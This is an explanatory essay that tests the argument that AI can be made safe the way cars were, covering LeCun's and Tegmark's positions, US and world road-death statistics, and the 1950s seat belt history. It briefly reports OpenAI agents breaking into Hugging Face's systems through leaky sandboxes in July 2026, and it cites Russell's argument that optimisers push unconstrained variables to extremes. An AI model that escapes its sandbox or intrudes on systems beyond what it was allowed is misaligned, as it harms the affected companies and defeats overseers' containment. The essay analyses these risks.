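# Car safety history and the argument that AI can be made safe in the same way

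## What does the comparison between AI and cars claim?

Early cars had no seat belts or air bags, and millions of people died on the roads over the twentieth century. Engineers, doctors, regulators and courts worked on the problem for decades, and driving a mile is now far less likely to kill someone than it was in the 1920s or even the 1960s. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect AI to follow the same course. They expect the first systems to fail and hurt some people, engineers to study the failures and fix the designs, and AI to eventually become about as dependable as a modern car.

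People who make this comparison use the history of car safety to answer researchers who think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and do irreparable damage, up to human extinction. If AI is like the car, then alignment, the work of making such systems reliably do what people want, is a difficult but familiar engineering job, and people can do much of it after the systems exist. But waiting to learn from accidents could be fatal if AI differs from the car in some important way.

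### LeCun's statement of the argument

The most prominent defender of the comparison is Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The three did much of the early work on deep learning, the neural-network method behind current AI. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build a different kind of AI. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the technology's risks.

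He gave the comparison its fullest form on Twitter in April 2023. He wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today was like worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920. AI would become safe as cars and airplanes had, through "a process of iterative refinement". He granted that small errors along the way might injure people, as they had on the roads and in the air, but said they "will not wipe out humanity". He didn't say it would be easy, and added that making jetliners reliable hadn't been easy either. He complained that people were declaring the problem unsolvable before anyone had a "semi credible design" for the machine, and said that until someone did, "we are discussing the sex of angels".

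LeCun wrote the post during an ongoing argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023) collects the exchange, and a comment there quotes the sentence that followed the one about angels. The worst that can happen, LeCun wrote, is that engineers won't find a good way to make these systems safe "and we won't deploy them".

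That sentence fits badly with the one about cars, because holding a product back until it is safe is a different policy from releasing it and fixing it afterward. Carmakers only did the latter. They sold the cars, people crashed them, and safety improvements came later. LeCun's reassurance therefore rests on two separate things, the historical record of cars and airplanes and a promise about what AI companies would do if AI didn't follow that record. One commenter on the Mowshowitz page similarly described the real disagreement with LeCun as being about how much warning people will get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop.

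Another commenter there quoted a friendlier reading by Ivan Vendrov, who argued that if the kind of AI LeCun wants to build becomes dominant, useful safety work will resemble current work on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each component alone, but the components interact in unforeseen ways across a huge range of environments, so the whole needs massive, continuing investment in testing and backup systems. On this reading, the comparison depends on which kind of AI gets built.

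### How the comparison changed between 2016 and 2026

LeCun first compared AI to cars in an early 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious. He wrote that a robot takeover would need a long run of stupid engineering mistakes and no regard at all for safety, like building a car with no safety belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off. The comparison is awkward because carmakers did sell cars without safety belts for decades.

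Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, objected in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016) that he knew of nobody who was worried about malevolent machines. The worry was about side effects. He quoted an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suppose a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but the goal people gave it depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, because nothing in the goal constrains them, and if people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible. Such a machine could have excellent brakes and belts and still cause harm, because the fault is in its objective, where an engineer checking for missing parts wouldn't look.

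LeCun replied to this sort of worry in 2019, in an online argument with Russell, Bengio and others that *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, such as staying switched on.) He thought one would have to be "rather incompetent" not to include a way of adding new terms to a machine's objective after it had behaved badly in some unforeseen way. Education and laws, he argued, serve the same purpose for people. Here he no longer assumes that competent people will avoid the error in advance, only that they will fix it afterward. This is the argument from iterative refinement, without the comparison to cars.

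By 2023 Yann LeCun's usual example was the jet engine. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at a press event in Paris that June, he compared his questioners to people asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. He said human-level AI would run in a data centre with an off switch, and "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build ...". He also opposed rules that would stall AI research.

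An interview from the same year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, contains a longer version of the argument. LeCun compared Yudkowsky's scenario, in which people switch on a superintelligent system and lose control at once, to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960, skipping all the tests and putting a thousand passengers aboard, which he said nobody would do. He said that people with real expertise had made airliners "super safe" through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and that AI still had to go through the same process. TIME's editors added a note after this answer saying that the trial and error that made aviation so safe had also killed thousands of passengers.

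The note doesn't contradict LeCun, who had granted in April that cars and airplanes hurt people, but it adds the harm that the phrase "fine tuning" leaves out. Elsewhere in the interview he evidently agreed, without quite saying so, that his argument works only for harms a society can absorb. Discussing the misuse of openly available AI, he said that the benefits are so large that people might want to live with the risks, as they did with the printing press. He then added that for anyone who believes the risks are existential, "the trade-off is not a trade-off". He called that belief a big jump and denied that the AI of 2023 posed any such risk.

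In July 2025, while still at Meta, LeCun told Nicholas Thompson of *The Atlantic* why he expected such harms to stay manageable (transcript in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, 2025). He said that human-level AI will not arrive all at once, and that engineers will first build systems at the level of a rat or a cat, which will give them time to work out how to make later systems safe. He also described a design in which the user gives the system an objective, and the system searches for actions that achieve it while obeying guardrails it is built to be unable to break. He said that choosing the guardrails is "not a solved problem", but not an infeasible one. He put the chance that some AI system will do something dangerous to at least some people at about the chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up.

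This last figure relies on the jetliner as it is today. The probability is tiny because of everything that happened during the jetliner's development, and AI is still at the beginning of its own. The figure also applies to a machine that nobody has built yet. LeCun said in the same conversation that the language models people do use have no real objective apart from the user's prompt, which he called "a very weak specification".

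Thompson pointed to a different gap: jetliners come from one of the most heavily regulated industries in the world, while AI companies were moving ahead with few rules or none. LeCun replied that there was no great difference. AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance already has to pass careful testing and get government authorisation, he said, and chatbots are exempt because their risk of major harm is small. This reply strengthens the comparison by making official approval part of the process of refinement. But the argument then also depends on regulators noticing when a chatbot has turned into something riskier, and acting on it.

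*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses cars as part of the history of deep learning. LeCun recalls his pride that neural networks for recognising images led within a few years to automatic emergency braking. He tells James Manyika, a Google executive, that Europe made the system compulsory and frontal collisions fell by 40 percent, though the endnote cites a narrower 2015 study of low-speed braking systems and rear-end crashes. LeCun draws no lesson about AI risk from the example, but the car-safety success he describes involved a legal requirement. He says of future systems that are better at research than scientists that "we will still be their boss".

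In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents, which he called "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, and he blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained them, for being "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

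This diagnosis may well be right, and it fits the car comparison, since an engineer can fix a leaky sandbox. But it is odd given the joke of 2016, when LeCun thought the dangerous machine would never exist because nobody would be foolish enough to design something so horribly. Ten years later, he uses horrible design to explain what one of the world's leading AI companies did.

LeCun argued in Seoul on 12 October 2026 against proposals by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. Park (2026), in the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*, quotes him as saying that developing AI is safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. He added that no system with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule over people, because AI advances gradually and across many fields.

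### The same seat belt, the opposite conclusion

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who also works on AI, had been using cars to argue against this view since at least 2017. In an essay that October, NHPR's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, he described a race between the growing power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. He wrote that humanity used to win this race by learning from mistakes: "We messed up with cars and then invented seat belts", just as fire had led to fire extinguishers. He called this "an awful strategy" for nuclear weapons or superintelligent AI, because even one mistake is unacceptable. In a PRI interview published in September 2017, he also gave the air bag as an example and said that with superhuman AI people should "get things right the first time", since that is probably the only chance they will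 have.

Tegmark told the same interviewer that stopping technology is impossible and that he wouldn't want to try. His model was the Apollo programme, whose leaders thought through everything that could go wrong before they put astronauts on a rocket. This is also engineering, but the learning happens before the launch.

LeCun and Tegmark agree that people made dangerous cars, saw the results and fixed the problems. Both tell this history in about a sentence, which leaves out the long interval between inventing a seat belt and getting one into every car. They disagree about how powerful the new technology is. LeCun expects engineers to learn how to build strong machines from the faults of a long series of weaker ones. Tegmark expects that, at some level of capability, the first serious fault will leave no chance to correct it. LeCun's post of April 2023 seems to have been a reply to Tegmark,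 which would explain why it reads like an answer to the seat belt example.

### Four premises

Taken apart, the argument that AI will become safe as cars did has four premises:

1. The early failures of cars were survivable for society.
2. Engineers learned from those failures and corrected them.
3. The correction came from ordinary engineering.
4. Failures of AI will resemble failures of cars in these respects.

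Two terms make the premises easier to test. A failure is *bounded* if its worst outcome is small compared with the society that has to respond to it. When a car's brakes fail and the driver dies, the police, the hospital, the courts and the car's maker can all still do their jobs. A failure is *recoverable* if people can afterwards find the cause and correct it, both in units already in use and in new ones. Investigators can take the wrecked car apart, and the maker can repair every other car with the same brakes.

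Car crashes have killed millions of people over a century, but they count as "bounded" failures because they happened one at a time and no single crash weakened the society that had to deal with it. Calling them bounded means that society could survive them, not that the deaths were fair or that so many were unavoidable.

A failure can also be bounded or recoverable without being both. Suppose a company publishes an AI model for anyone to download and then finds a dangerous flaw in it. Even if the harm is quite limited, the failure isn't fully recoverable, because the company can't call the copies back. LeCun is one of the leading advocates of publishing models this way, because he thinks systems become safer when more people look at them.

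The premise that ordinary engineering made cars safe can mean two things. It might mean that carmakers made the improvements voluntarily, as part of building a better product. Or it might mean only that the remedies were engineering ones, such as belts and stronger doors, even if someone else forced companies to install them. LeCun's talk of fine tuning by talented engineers suggests the first meaning, while his answer to Thompson about government authorisation needs only the second. If engineers had the remedies but companies didn't use them until they were forced to, only the second meaning would be true, and the comparison would become an argument for regulating AI.

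The comparison between AI and cars may hold for only some AI systems. The break-in at Hugging Face was limited and, if LeCun is right about the sandboxes, also recoverable. Tegmark could accept all of that and still maintain his claim, which is about machines more capable than the people who would have to do the repairs.

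## How many people died while cars became safer?

The road injuries that LeCun conceded have killed about four million people since 1900 in the United States alone. Americans kept driving more, so most of these deaths came after driving a mile had already become several times less dangerous than it was for the first motorists.

### The American record

Henry Hale Bliss was the first American known to have died under a car. He was stepping off a trolley in Manhattan on 13 September 1899 when an electric taxi ran over him, and he died the next day, according to Smithsonian magazine's *On This Day in 1899, a Car Fatally Struck a Pedestrian*. (A car had killed Bridget Driscoll in London three years earlier.)

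The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the US roads agency, publishes a yearly record that starts just after Bliss's death. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) supplies every column of this table except the last, which shows the same deaths divided by the resident population.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 10,000 vehicles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
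|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 36 | 0.1 | 36.00 | 45.0 | 0.05 |
| 1913 | 4,079 | 10 | 39.80 | 32.4 | 4.2 |
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 270 | 14.00 | 12.6 | 29.4 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 | 5.4 | 25.9 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
| 2011 | 32,479 | 2,946 | 1.10 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 | 1.5 | 13.0 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 | 1.3 | 11.5 |

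Annual deaths climbed for about seventy years, with a few interruptions, and peaked at 55,600 in 1972. The largest interruption came during the Second World War, when deaths fell by 40 percent between 1941 and 1943. Americans also drove 38 percent less over those years, so deaths per mile hardly changed.

After 1972, annual road deaths fell unevenly to 32,479 in 2011, the lowest number since 1949, even though Americans were driving almost seven times as far as in 1949. Deaths then rose by a third in ten years, to 43,230 in 2021. During the Second World War, deaths had fallen along with driving, but in the pandemic year of 2020, Americans drove 11 percent less than the year before and road deaths rose 7 percent.

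The toll has since fallen. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards and counts road deaths, estimated 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). For the first half of 2026, it estimated 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 (*First Half 2026 Traffic Deaths Hit Near-Record Low*).

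That last rate covers only the first half of a year, which is usually safer than the second. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year. The lowest full-year rate is still 1.08, from 2014, so the average mile of American driving was about as deadly in 2025 as it had been eleven years earlier, despite eleven years of newer car models. The rate has fallen over the long run, but for stretches of a decade or so it has stayed flat or risen. It also rose from 4.92 in 1961 to 5.50 by the time Congress passed the first federal vehicle safety law in 1966.

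FHWA's mileage figures for the earliest years are probably rough. Since 1976, FHWA has also counted only people who die within 30 days of a crash, but the effect of that change is small. For 1975, FHWA lists 45,500 deaths, while *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group, lists 44,525 from the federal census that uses the 30-day rule.

### Vehicles, miles or people

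Deaths per 10,000 vehicles relate the toll to the number of vehicles. Deaths per 100 million miles measure how dangerous it is to drive a given distance. Deaths per 100,000 people measure an average resident's chance of dying on the road in a year, whether or not they drive.

Between 1923 and 1937, deaths per mile fell by a third, but deaths per vehicle rose slightly because the average vehicle went from covering about 5,600 miles a year to about 9,000. Deaths per person rose by 84 percent because the number of vehicles also doubled. In 1937, someone could have used the same government figures to argue that cars had become safer or that they had become more dangerous.

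A simple identity connects the danger of driving to the danger of living among drivers:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles driven per person

In 1937 Americans drove about 2,100 miles per resident, and there were 14.00 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 29 per 100,000 people. In 2024 they drove about 9,700 miles per resident, and there were 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 11.5 per 100,000 people. The death rate per mile was almost twelve times lower in 2024, but the average resident's yearly risk had fallen only to about two-fifths of its 1937 level because people drove so much more.

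People who compare AI with cars usually have the death rate per mile in mind, which is the right measure of whether engineers, road builders and others made driving safer. The death rate per person is a better measure of the harm to society, and it is much less encouraging. It rose for most of the car's first four decades, and in 1972 it was still only a tenth below its 1937 level. Driving a mile in the United States was nearly five times safer in 1972 than in 1923, but an American was more likely to die in a crash in 1972.

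### Why the official counts differ

The National Safety Council, a nonprofit organisation, keeps a separate series with somewhat larger numbers. According to its *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell by 95 percent, from 33.38 in 1913 to 1.57 in 2023. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by 93 percent, from 18.65 in 1923, the first year for which the Council has a mileage estimate, to 1.38 in 2023. Deaths per 100,000 people peaked at 30.8 in 1937 and had fallen to 13.4 by 2023. But the number of deaths a year rose more than tenfold, from 4,200 in 1913 to 44,762 in 2023.

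The National Safety Council uses death certificates to count everyone who dies within a year of a crash, including crashes in driveways, in parking lots and on private roads. NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The Council's *Comparison of NSC and NHTSA Estimates* puts the later deaths that NHTSA leaves out at 800 to 1,000 a year, and the deaths off public roads at 900 to 1,900.

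For 2024, the National Safety Council reports 42,789 deaths and NHTSA reports 39,254. The two categories account for at most 2,900 of the 3,535 difference. Some of the rest may come from differences between doctors' death certificates and police crash reports.

Either series can be used to follow a trend, but mixing them can make a falling rate appear to rise. NHTSA's rate for the first half of the year fell from 1.05 in 2025 to 1.02 in 2026, and the rate in the National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* fell from 1.16 to 1.12. Combining NHTSA's 2025 figure with the Council's 2026 figure would show a 7 percent increase.

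### What the 1923 rate would mean today

According to the Council's figures, Americans drove 3,294 billion miles in 2024, and 42,789 people died in crashes. At the 1923 rate of 18.65 deaths per 100 million miles, the toll would have been fourteen times higher, at about 614,000 people, or one in every 550 Americans.

The answer depends heavily on whether the death rate is per vehicle or per person. At the Council's 1913 rate per vehicle, the vehicles registered in 2024 would account for about 993,000 deaths. At the 1937 rate per person, the toll would be about 105,000. The base years also differ, but most of the gap comes from the choice of denominator.

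These figures are not forecasts, because a country losing 614,000 people a year on its roads would have cut back on driving or never driven so much in the first place. For the same reason, the difference between the hypothetical toll and the real one doesn't measure the lives saved by seat belts and better brakes. The fall in the death rate also reflects changes in roads, drivers, medical care and where people drive.

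### Four million deaths

FHWA's yearly figures add up to 4.05 million deaths from 1900 to 2024, and NHTSA's estimates for 2025 and the first half of 2026 bring the total to about 4.1 million. This is a slight undercount because it omits off-road deaths and, from 1976, deaths more than 30 days after the crash. NHTSA estimates that crashes also injured 2.4 million people in 2024 alone. The Council, which counts anyone who needed medical attention, puts that number at 4.9 million.

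About 1.5 million of the roughly 4 million deaths since 1900 happened before the end of 1966. The other 2.5 million or so happened afterward, while federal law applied to vehicle safety and the death rate per mile fell by another 78 percent. Half of the deaths have happened since 1975.

Early cars were deadlier, but there were few of them. Most of the deaths came later, from safer cars, because there were so many more of them and they were driven so much farther. When a technology spreads faster than its failure rate falls, total harm grows even as each unit gets safer, as happened with cars until the 1970s.

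### The world toll

Most road deaths now happen outside the countries where cars first became common. The World Health Organization estimates in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) that crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025. At that rate, the world loses as many people in crashes every three and a half years as the United States has lost in its whole history of driving.

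The 21 percent in the headline is the fall in deaths per person since 2011. The total number of deaths fell by only 9 percent, according to *WHO new data*, by the road safety charity iRAP. Over the same years, the world added more than a billion motor vehicles.

Researchers at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation have a higher estimate of 1.34 million deaths in 2023, along with 50.9 million injuries (The Star, 2026). The difference of roughly 180,000 deaths is far too large for two years of progress to explain. Some countries lack complete data, so the researchers had to estimate (Stobbe, 2026, *Rich countries have cut road deaths by more than 30%*), and nobody knows the true number to within 100,000 people.

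WHO's *Road traffic injuries* (2026) attributes 92 percent of road deaths to low- and middle-income countries. According to DevelopmentAid's *Road safety and traffic accidents*, which draws on WHO's 2023 status report, low-income countries have 9 percent of the world's people and under 1 percent of its vehicles, but 13 percent of its road deaths. High-income countries have 16 percent of the people, 28 percent of the vehicles and 8 percent of the deaths. Low-income countries therefore have at least 45 times as many deaths per vehicle as high-income countries, but only about three times as many per person. The United States in 1913 also had few cars and many deaths per car.

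The trend also varied by region. WHO found that in the decade to 2021, road deaths fell by 36 percent in its European region, rose by 17 percent in its African region, and did not change in the Americas.

### Survivable for whom?

The first premise of the comparison with AI is that society could survive the car's early failures, and the record supports this for society as a whole. Even in 1937, the year with the highest death rate per person, road crashes killed about one American in 3,200. WHO estimates that crashes cost most countries 3 percent of national income, which is a heavy burden but doesn't stop a government or an economy from working.

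Crashes were also bounded failures, as the comparison with AI requires. In 2024, by NHTSA's count, 39,254 people died in 36,297 fatal crashes, or about 1.08 deaths per crash. The crashes happened in every state, at an average of 99 a day. If the same four million people had all died in a single year, such as 1913, the country would have lost one person in 24. Whether a society can live with a technology therefore depends at least as much on the failures being spread out as on the total number of deaths.

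Both the risk of dying on the road and the gains in safety have varied by age. WHO lists road injury as the leading cause of death between the ages of 5 and 29. In the United States, according to IIHS, crash deaths per person fell by 80 percent between 1975 and 2024 for children 12 and under, but by only 27 percent for people aged 35 to 69.

Car safety is furthest from a finished success in poorer countries. Seat belts and air bags already exist, but Stobbe reports that air bags and seat belt laws are more common in rich countries. Many of the people at risk would get little protection from either device anyway, since more than half of those who die on the world's roads are, like Bliss, outside a car.

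## What did engineers know before 1966, and why did few cars have it?

Engineers first learned to protect the people inside the car. By the mid-1950s, researchers in the United States knew what killed drivers and passengers in a crash and had a list of fairly cheap changes that would save many of them. Carmakers adopted some of these changes, but they sold the most useful one, the seat belt, as an optional extra, and few buyers ordered it.

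### The second collision

When a car hits a wall, someone without a belt keeps moving at the car's old speed until they hit the dashboard, the windscreen or the steering wheel. Safety researchers call this impact the second collision, and it causes most of the injuries.

Suppose a car travelling at speed *v* stops evenly over a distance *d*. Its deceleration is

a = v² / 2d

At 30 miles an hour, *v* is 13.4 metres per second. If the front of the car crumples by 0.6 metres, the deceleration is 13.4² / 1.2, or about 150 metres per second squared. That is roughly 15 times the acceleration of a falling object, or 15 g. A passenger strapped to the car slows down at about the same rate, so someone weighing 70 kilograms experiences a force of about one tonne for less than a tenth of a second.

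An unbelted passenger has to lose the same speed over a much shorter distance. While the car travels its last 0.6 metres, he travels 1.2, so he moves 0.6 metres forward inside the car. That is about the distance to the dashboard, which he reaches just as the car stops. If his body and the metal give way by a total of 3 centimetres, his deceleration is 13.4² / 0.06, or about 300 g, and the force on him is about 20 tonnes.

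William Harper, a consulting physicist in California, worked through almost the same example in *Prevention and Reduction of Injuries in Traffic Collisions* (1953). He assumed that the car stopped in two feet and the passenger in two inches, and calculated decelerations of 15 g for the car and 176 g for the passenger. He compared the car to a suit of armour and thought it made no sense for motorists to ride in it without strapping it on.

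The shape of whatever the passenger hits also matters. Harper cited experiments in which it took about 50 foot-pounds to fracture a skull against a smooth, flat surface, but only four or five against something as small as a radio knob. A designer could therefore prevent some deaths just by removing the knobs. The belts of Harper's day crossed only the lap, and he wrote that in a bad head-on crash the body would still pivot at the hips and the head might still hit the dashboard. Full protection required a shoulder harness and a helmet, and he had little hope that motorists would accept either.

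### How researchers worked this out

None of this would have helped if 15 g were enough to kill. Hugh De Haven, an American inventor, did the early work on how much force a body can take. He was training as a military pilot in 1917 when another plane collided with his. He survived, and came to blame his worst internal injuries on the pointed buckle of his safety belt. Ralph Nader, the lawyer whose 1965 book made car safety a political issue, describes in *Head Knocker/Hugh DeHaven and Collision Safety* how De Haven then studied people who had survived falls that should have killed them. One man fell from a 175-foot smokestack onto loose rubble, hit it with a force that De Haven estimated at nearly 25,000 pounds, and was back at work after a day in hospital.

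De Haven published his analysis of such falls in 1942. He concluded that the body can briefly survive 200 g if the force acts across it rather than from head to foot. On that estimate, the strapped-in passenger in the example is well within the limit and the unbelted one is far outside it. Also in 1942, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Hugh DeHaven*, he founded a project at Cornell University's medical centre to study injuries in plane crashes. William Haddon, a doctor who later became the government's first head of vehicle safety, recalls in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* that almost everyone else then thought the only task was to prevent crashes.

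*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for NHTSA, traces how the work moved from planes to cars. In 1949 Elmer Paul, a sergeant in the Indiana State Police, began asking officers to record exactly how people died in crashes they might have survived. In 1951 an insurer, Liberty Mutual, and a belt manufacturer, Hickok, asked Cornell to study injuries in cars. By 1953 De Haven was running a project in which police and doctors in parts of three states filled in long forms on every wreck. The belt manufacturer had an interest in the answer, but the US Army was also a sponsor, because it was losing soldiers in car crashes.

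The project's first big result was that car doors were bursting open in crashes, and the people who flew out did much worse than those who stayed inside. Most motorists had believed it was lucky to be "thrown clear" of a crash. Tourin's *Ejection and Automobile Fatalities* (1958) analysed 3,261 cars and found that 12.1 percent of the people ejected had died, against 2.5 percent of those who stayed in.

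Violent crashes both open doors and kill people, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that ejection is deadly. Tourin therefore sorted people by seat and by five grades of crash severity, and compared those in the same group. In moderately severe crashes, for example, 6 of the 578 front passengers who stayed inside died. At that rate, about 1 of the 115 who were ejected would have died, but 14 did. Over the whole sample, he calculated that ejection accounted for 68 of 268 deaths, or about a quarter. Within each broad severity grade, the ejected people may still have been in worse crashes, so the true share could be somewhat lower.

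Many drivers thought that the steering wheel would shield them, but the researchers found that crashes often pushed it into the driver's chest, according to *1957 Cornell-Liberty Safety Car* (2016) from The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. De Haven compared the way people rode in cars to "shipping fragile, valuable objects loose inside a container", as quoted in The Rumpus' *What’s Good for General Motors Was…* (2009).

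In 1957, Cornell and Liberty Mutual applied these findings to a Ford Fairlane, giving it more than 60 protective features, including seat belts, head restraints, padded surfaces and folding doors that latched in three places. The driver sat in the middle and steered with a pair of handles. Nader (1958), then a young lawyer, reported in *The American Automobile Designed for Death?* that its occupants could walk away from a 50-mph head-on crash with minor scratches. That was probably a calculation, because the car preserved at The Henry Ford museum did not run. Its builders never meant to sell it, but they hoped it would embarrass the industry into copying some of its features. Most of these didn't depend on the odd ones, like the handles.

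### Blaming the driver

Most of the people responsible for road safety were trying to prevent accidents. Police enforced traffic laws, schools taught driving, and safety campaigns told people to slow down. Harper objected that these efforts addressed the causes of accidents but not the causes of injuries. He wrote that a blind intersection may cause a collision, but it doesn't fracture anyone's skull.

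The industry liked the older view and had a statistic to support it. *Design Factors in Automotive Safety* (1956), an engineering paper, attributed only 14 percent of accidents over 13 years on the Pennsylvania Turnpike to vehicle failures. The figure may be accurate, but it describes only what started the crashes. If a driver fell asleep, crashed and was killed by a rigid steering column, the crash would count as a driver failure.

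General Motors (GM), which sold about half of all American cars, thought that safety meant preventing accidents, and that this was a job for the police, driving schools and road builders, not carmakers. According to Ronan, its engineering vice-president, Charles Chayne, said of seat belts, "They just define where you will fold under pressure". In 1955 the carmakers' trade association set up a seat belt committee led by GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot. The committee concluded that belts were not essential for safe driving, and that engineers could not ethically recommend them until someone had shown that they didn't make injuries worse. Ford and Chrysler refused to accept the report, and the association never published it.

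GM had some reason to be cautious. A belt buckle had nearly killed De Haven, and in 1955 most of the good evidence for belts came from planes, including a Cornell study of 1,039 survivors of light-aircraft crashes. But GM's own evidence was much worse. The company relied on an Ohio State University experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a falling cage with window-washers' belts across their stomachs. When Cornell asked GM to help pay for the car study that could have settled the question, Chayne refused, as did the company's president and its honorary chairman. Ford and Chrysler paid $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half the project's budget.

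The American Medical Association asked carmakers in 1954 to consider seat belts for all cars. In 1955, the American College of Surgeons asked for belts, stronger doors and interiors that absorb energy. By that November, a Michigan delegate had asked the Medical Association to call for federal regulation.

### Why a buyer couldn't just ask for a safer car

Carmakers competed on looks and horsepower, which a customer could judge in the showroom. Nader quoted an industry representative who said that a square foot of chrome sold ten times as many cars as the best safety door latch. A maker that spent money on latches would raise its costs while a rival spent the same money on tail fins. Harper saw a stalemate in which the makers did nothing because the public wasn't demanding safety, and the public didn't know what to demand.

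Someone who knew about seat belts could buy one, but it was a nuisance. Ronan puts the average price of an acceptable belt in 1956 at about $10 per person. Installing it meant drilling through the car floor without hitting the fuel line, which took a mechanic a couple of hours. Some belts stained clothes. People also worried that a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, though Cornell found fire in only 0.2 percent of injury crashes and submersion in 0.3 percent.

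Many of the belts were also bad. Consumers Union, which tests products for its members, bought 39 brands in 1956 and failed 26 of them. Buckles broke and stitching tore, and the belts that failed included some that dealers offered with Chevrolets and Pontiacs. The country's main standards body had tried to set a common standard in 1955 but dropped the project after the makers' association called it premature.

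### Ford tries to sell safety

Ford was the exception for about six months. Its safety engineer, Alex Haynes, had come from the aviation industry and had been running crash research since 1951. In 1955 Ford compared 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 similar ones that didn't, and found about 60 percent less injury with belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division and later became US Secretary of Defense, decided to build the sales campaign for the 1956 models around results like these.

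Ford called the package Lifeguard Design. Every car came with stronger door latches, a steering wheel with a recessed hub and a mirror that was less likely to shatter. Padding for the dashboard and sun visors cost $16 extra, or $25 with belts. Ford had considered the price of putting belts in every car. At about $5 a belt and five belts a car, it would have spent $37.5 million on 1.5 million cars, and most customers hadn't asked for belts and might not wear them.

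Ford raised its advertising budget by 30 percent, to nearly $22 million, and set aside a third for safety. Cornell's John Moore, who had succeeded De Haven, introduced the new models on national television. In another broadcast, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Ford also sent dealers brochures that showed photographs of crashed Fords beside crashed Chevrolets. Chevrolet, meanwhile, advertised its car with the slogan "the hot one's even hotter".

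Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford in late December 1955. In January Ford's management told its publicists to play down safety, and by late summer the advertisements no longer mentioned it. People in the industry took the episode as proof that "safety doesn't sell".

### Did safety sell?

Ford's market share doesn't support the saying. It rose from 27.6 percent of new-car registrations in 1955 to 28.4 percent in 1956, a poor year for every maker, while GM's stayed at 50.8 percent. (Ronan also gives sales figures, but they come from counts that don't agree with each other, so the shares are a better guide.) The shares don't show that safety sold cars either, because Ford's rose again in 1957, to 30.4 percent, after the safety advertising had stopped.

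Chevrolet had also restyled its 1956 cars while Ford had barely changed its own, which complicates the comparison. Some historians give this as one reason for Ford's safety campaign. Some Ford officials thought safety had sold an extra 200,000 cars, but they were comparing actual sales with their own forecast. Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety* concludes that most buyers ignored the campaign, which seems about right for the cars as a whole.

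The extras are better evidence, because customers had to choose them. Ford said that one buyer in seven ordered belts in the first year, and 45 percent ordered padding. By comparison, 4 percent had ordered power steering in its first year, and 6 percent tinted glass. McNamara told a congressional committee that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making 50 a month, and couldn't keep its dealers stocked. These are Ford's own figures, and Ronan also cites a lower one for the belts, 11.2 percent. Even so, the belts were hardly a commercial failure.

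It failed as a way of protecting people. After the most expensive safety campaign any carmaker had run, at least six in seven Ford buyers still had no belts, and Ronan thinks that no more than 5 to 7 percent of buyers across the industry ordered them. Garrett's *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Door Locks on Pre-1956 and Post-1955 Automobiles* cites California crash data in which about 3 percent of the cars had belts and only a third of the people who could have worn one did, so roughly one person in a hundred was wearing a belt.

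A company could therefore make money from safety, despite the saying "safety doesn't sell", but the saying was nearly right that the market would not put a belt on everyone.

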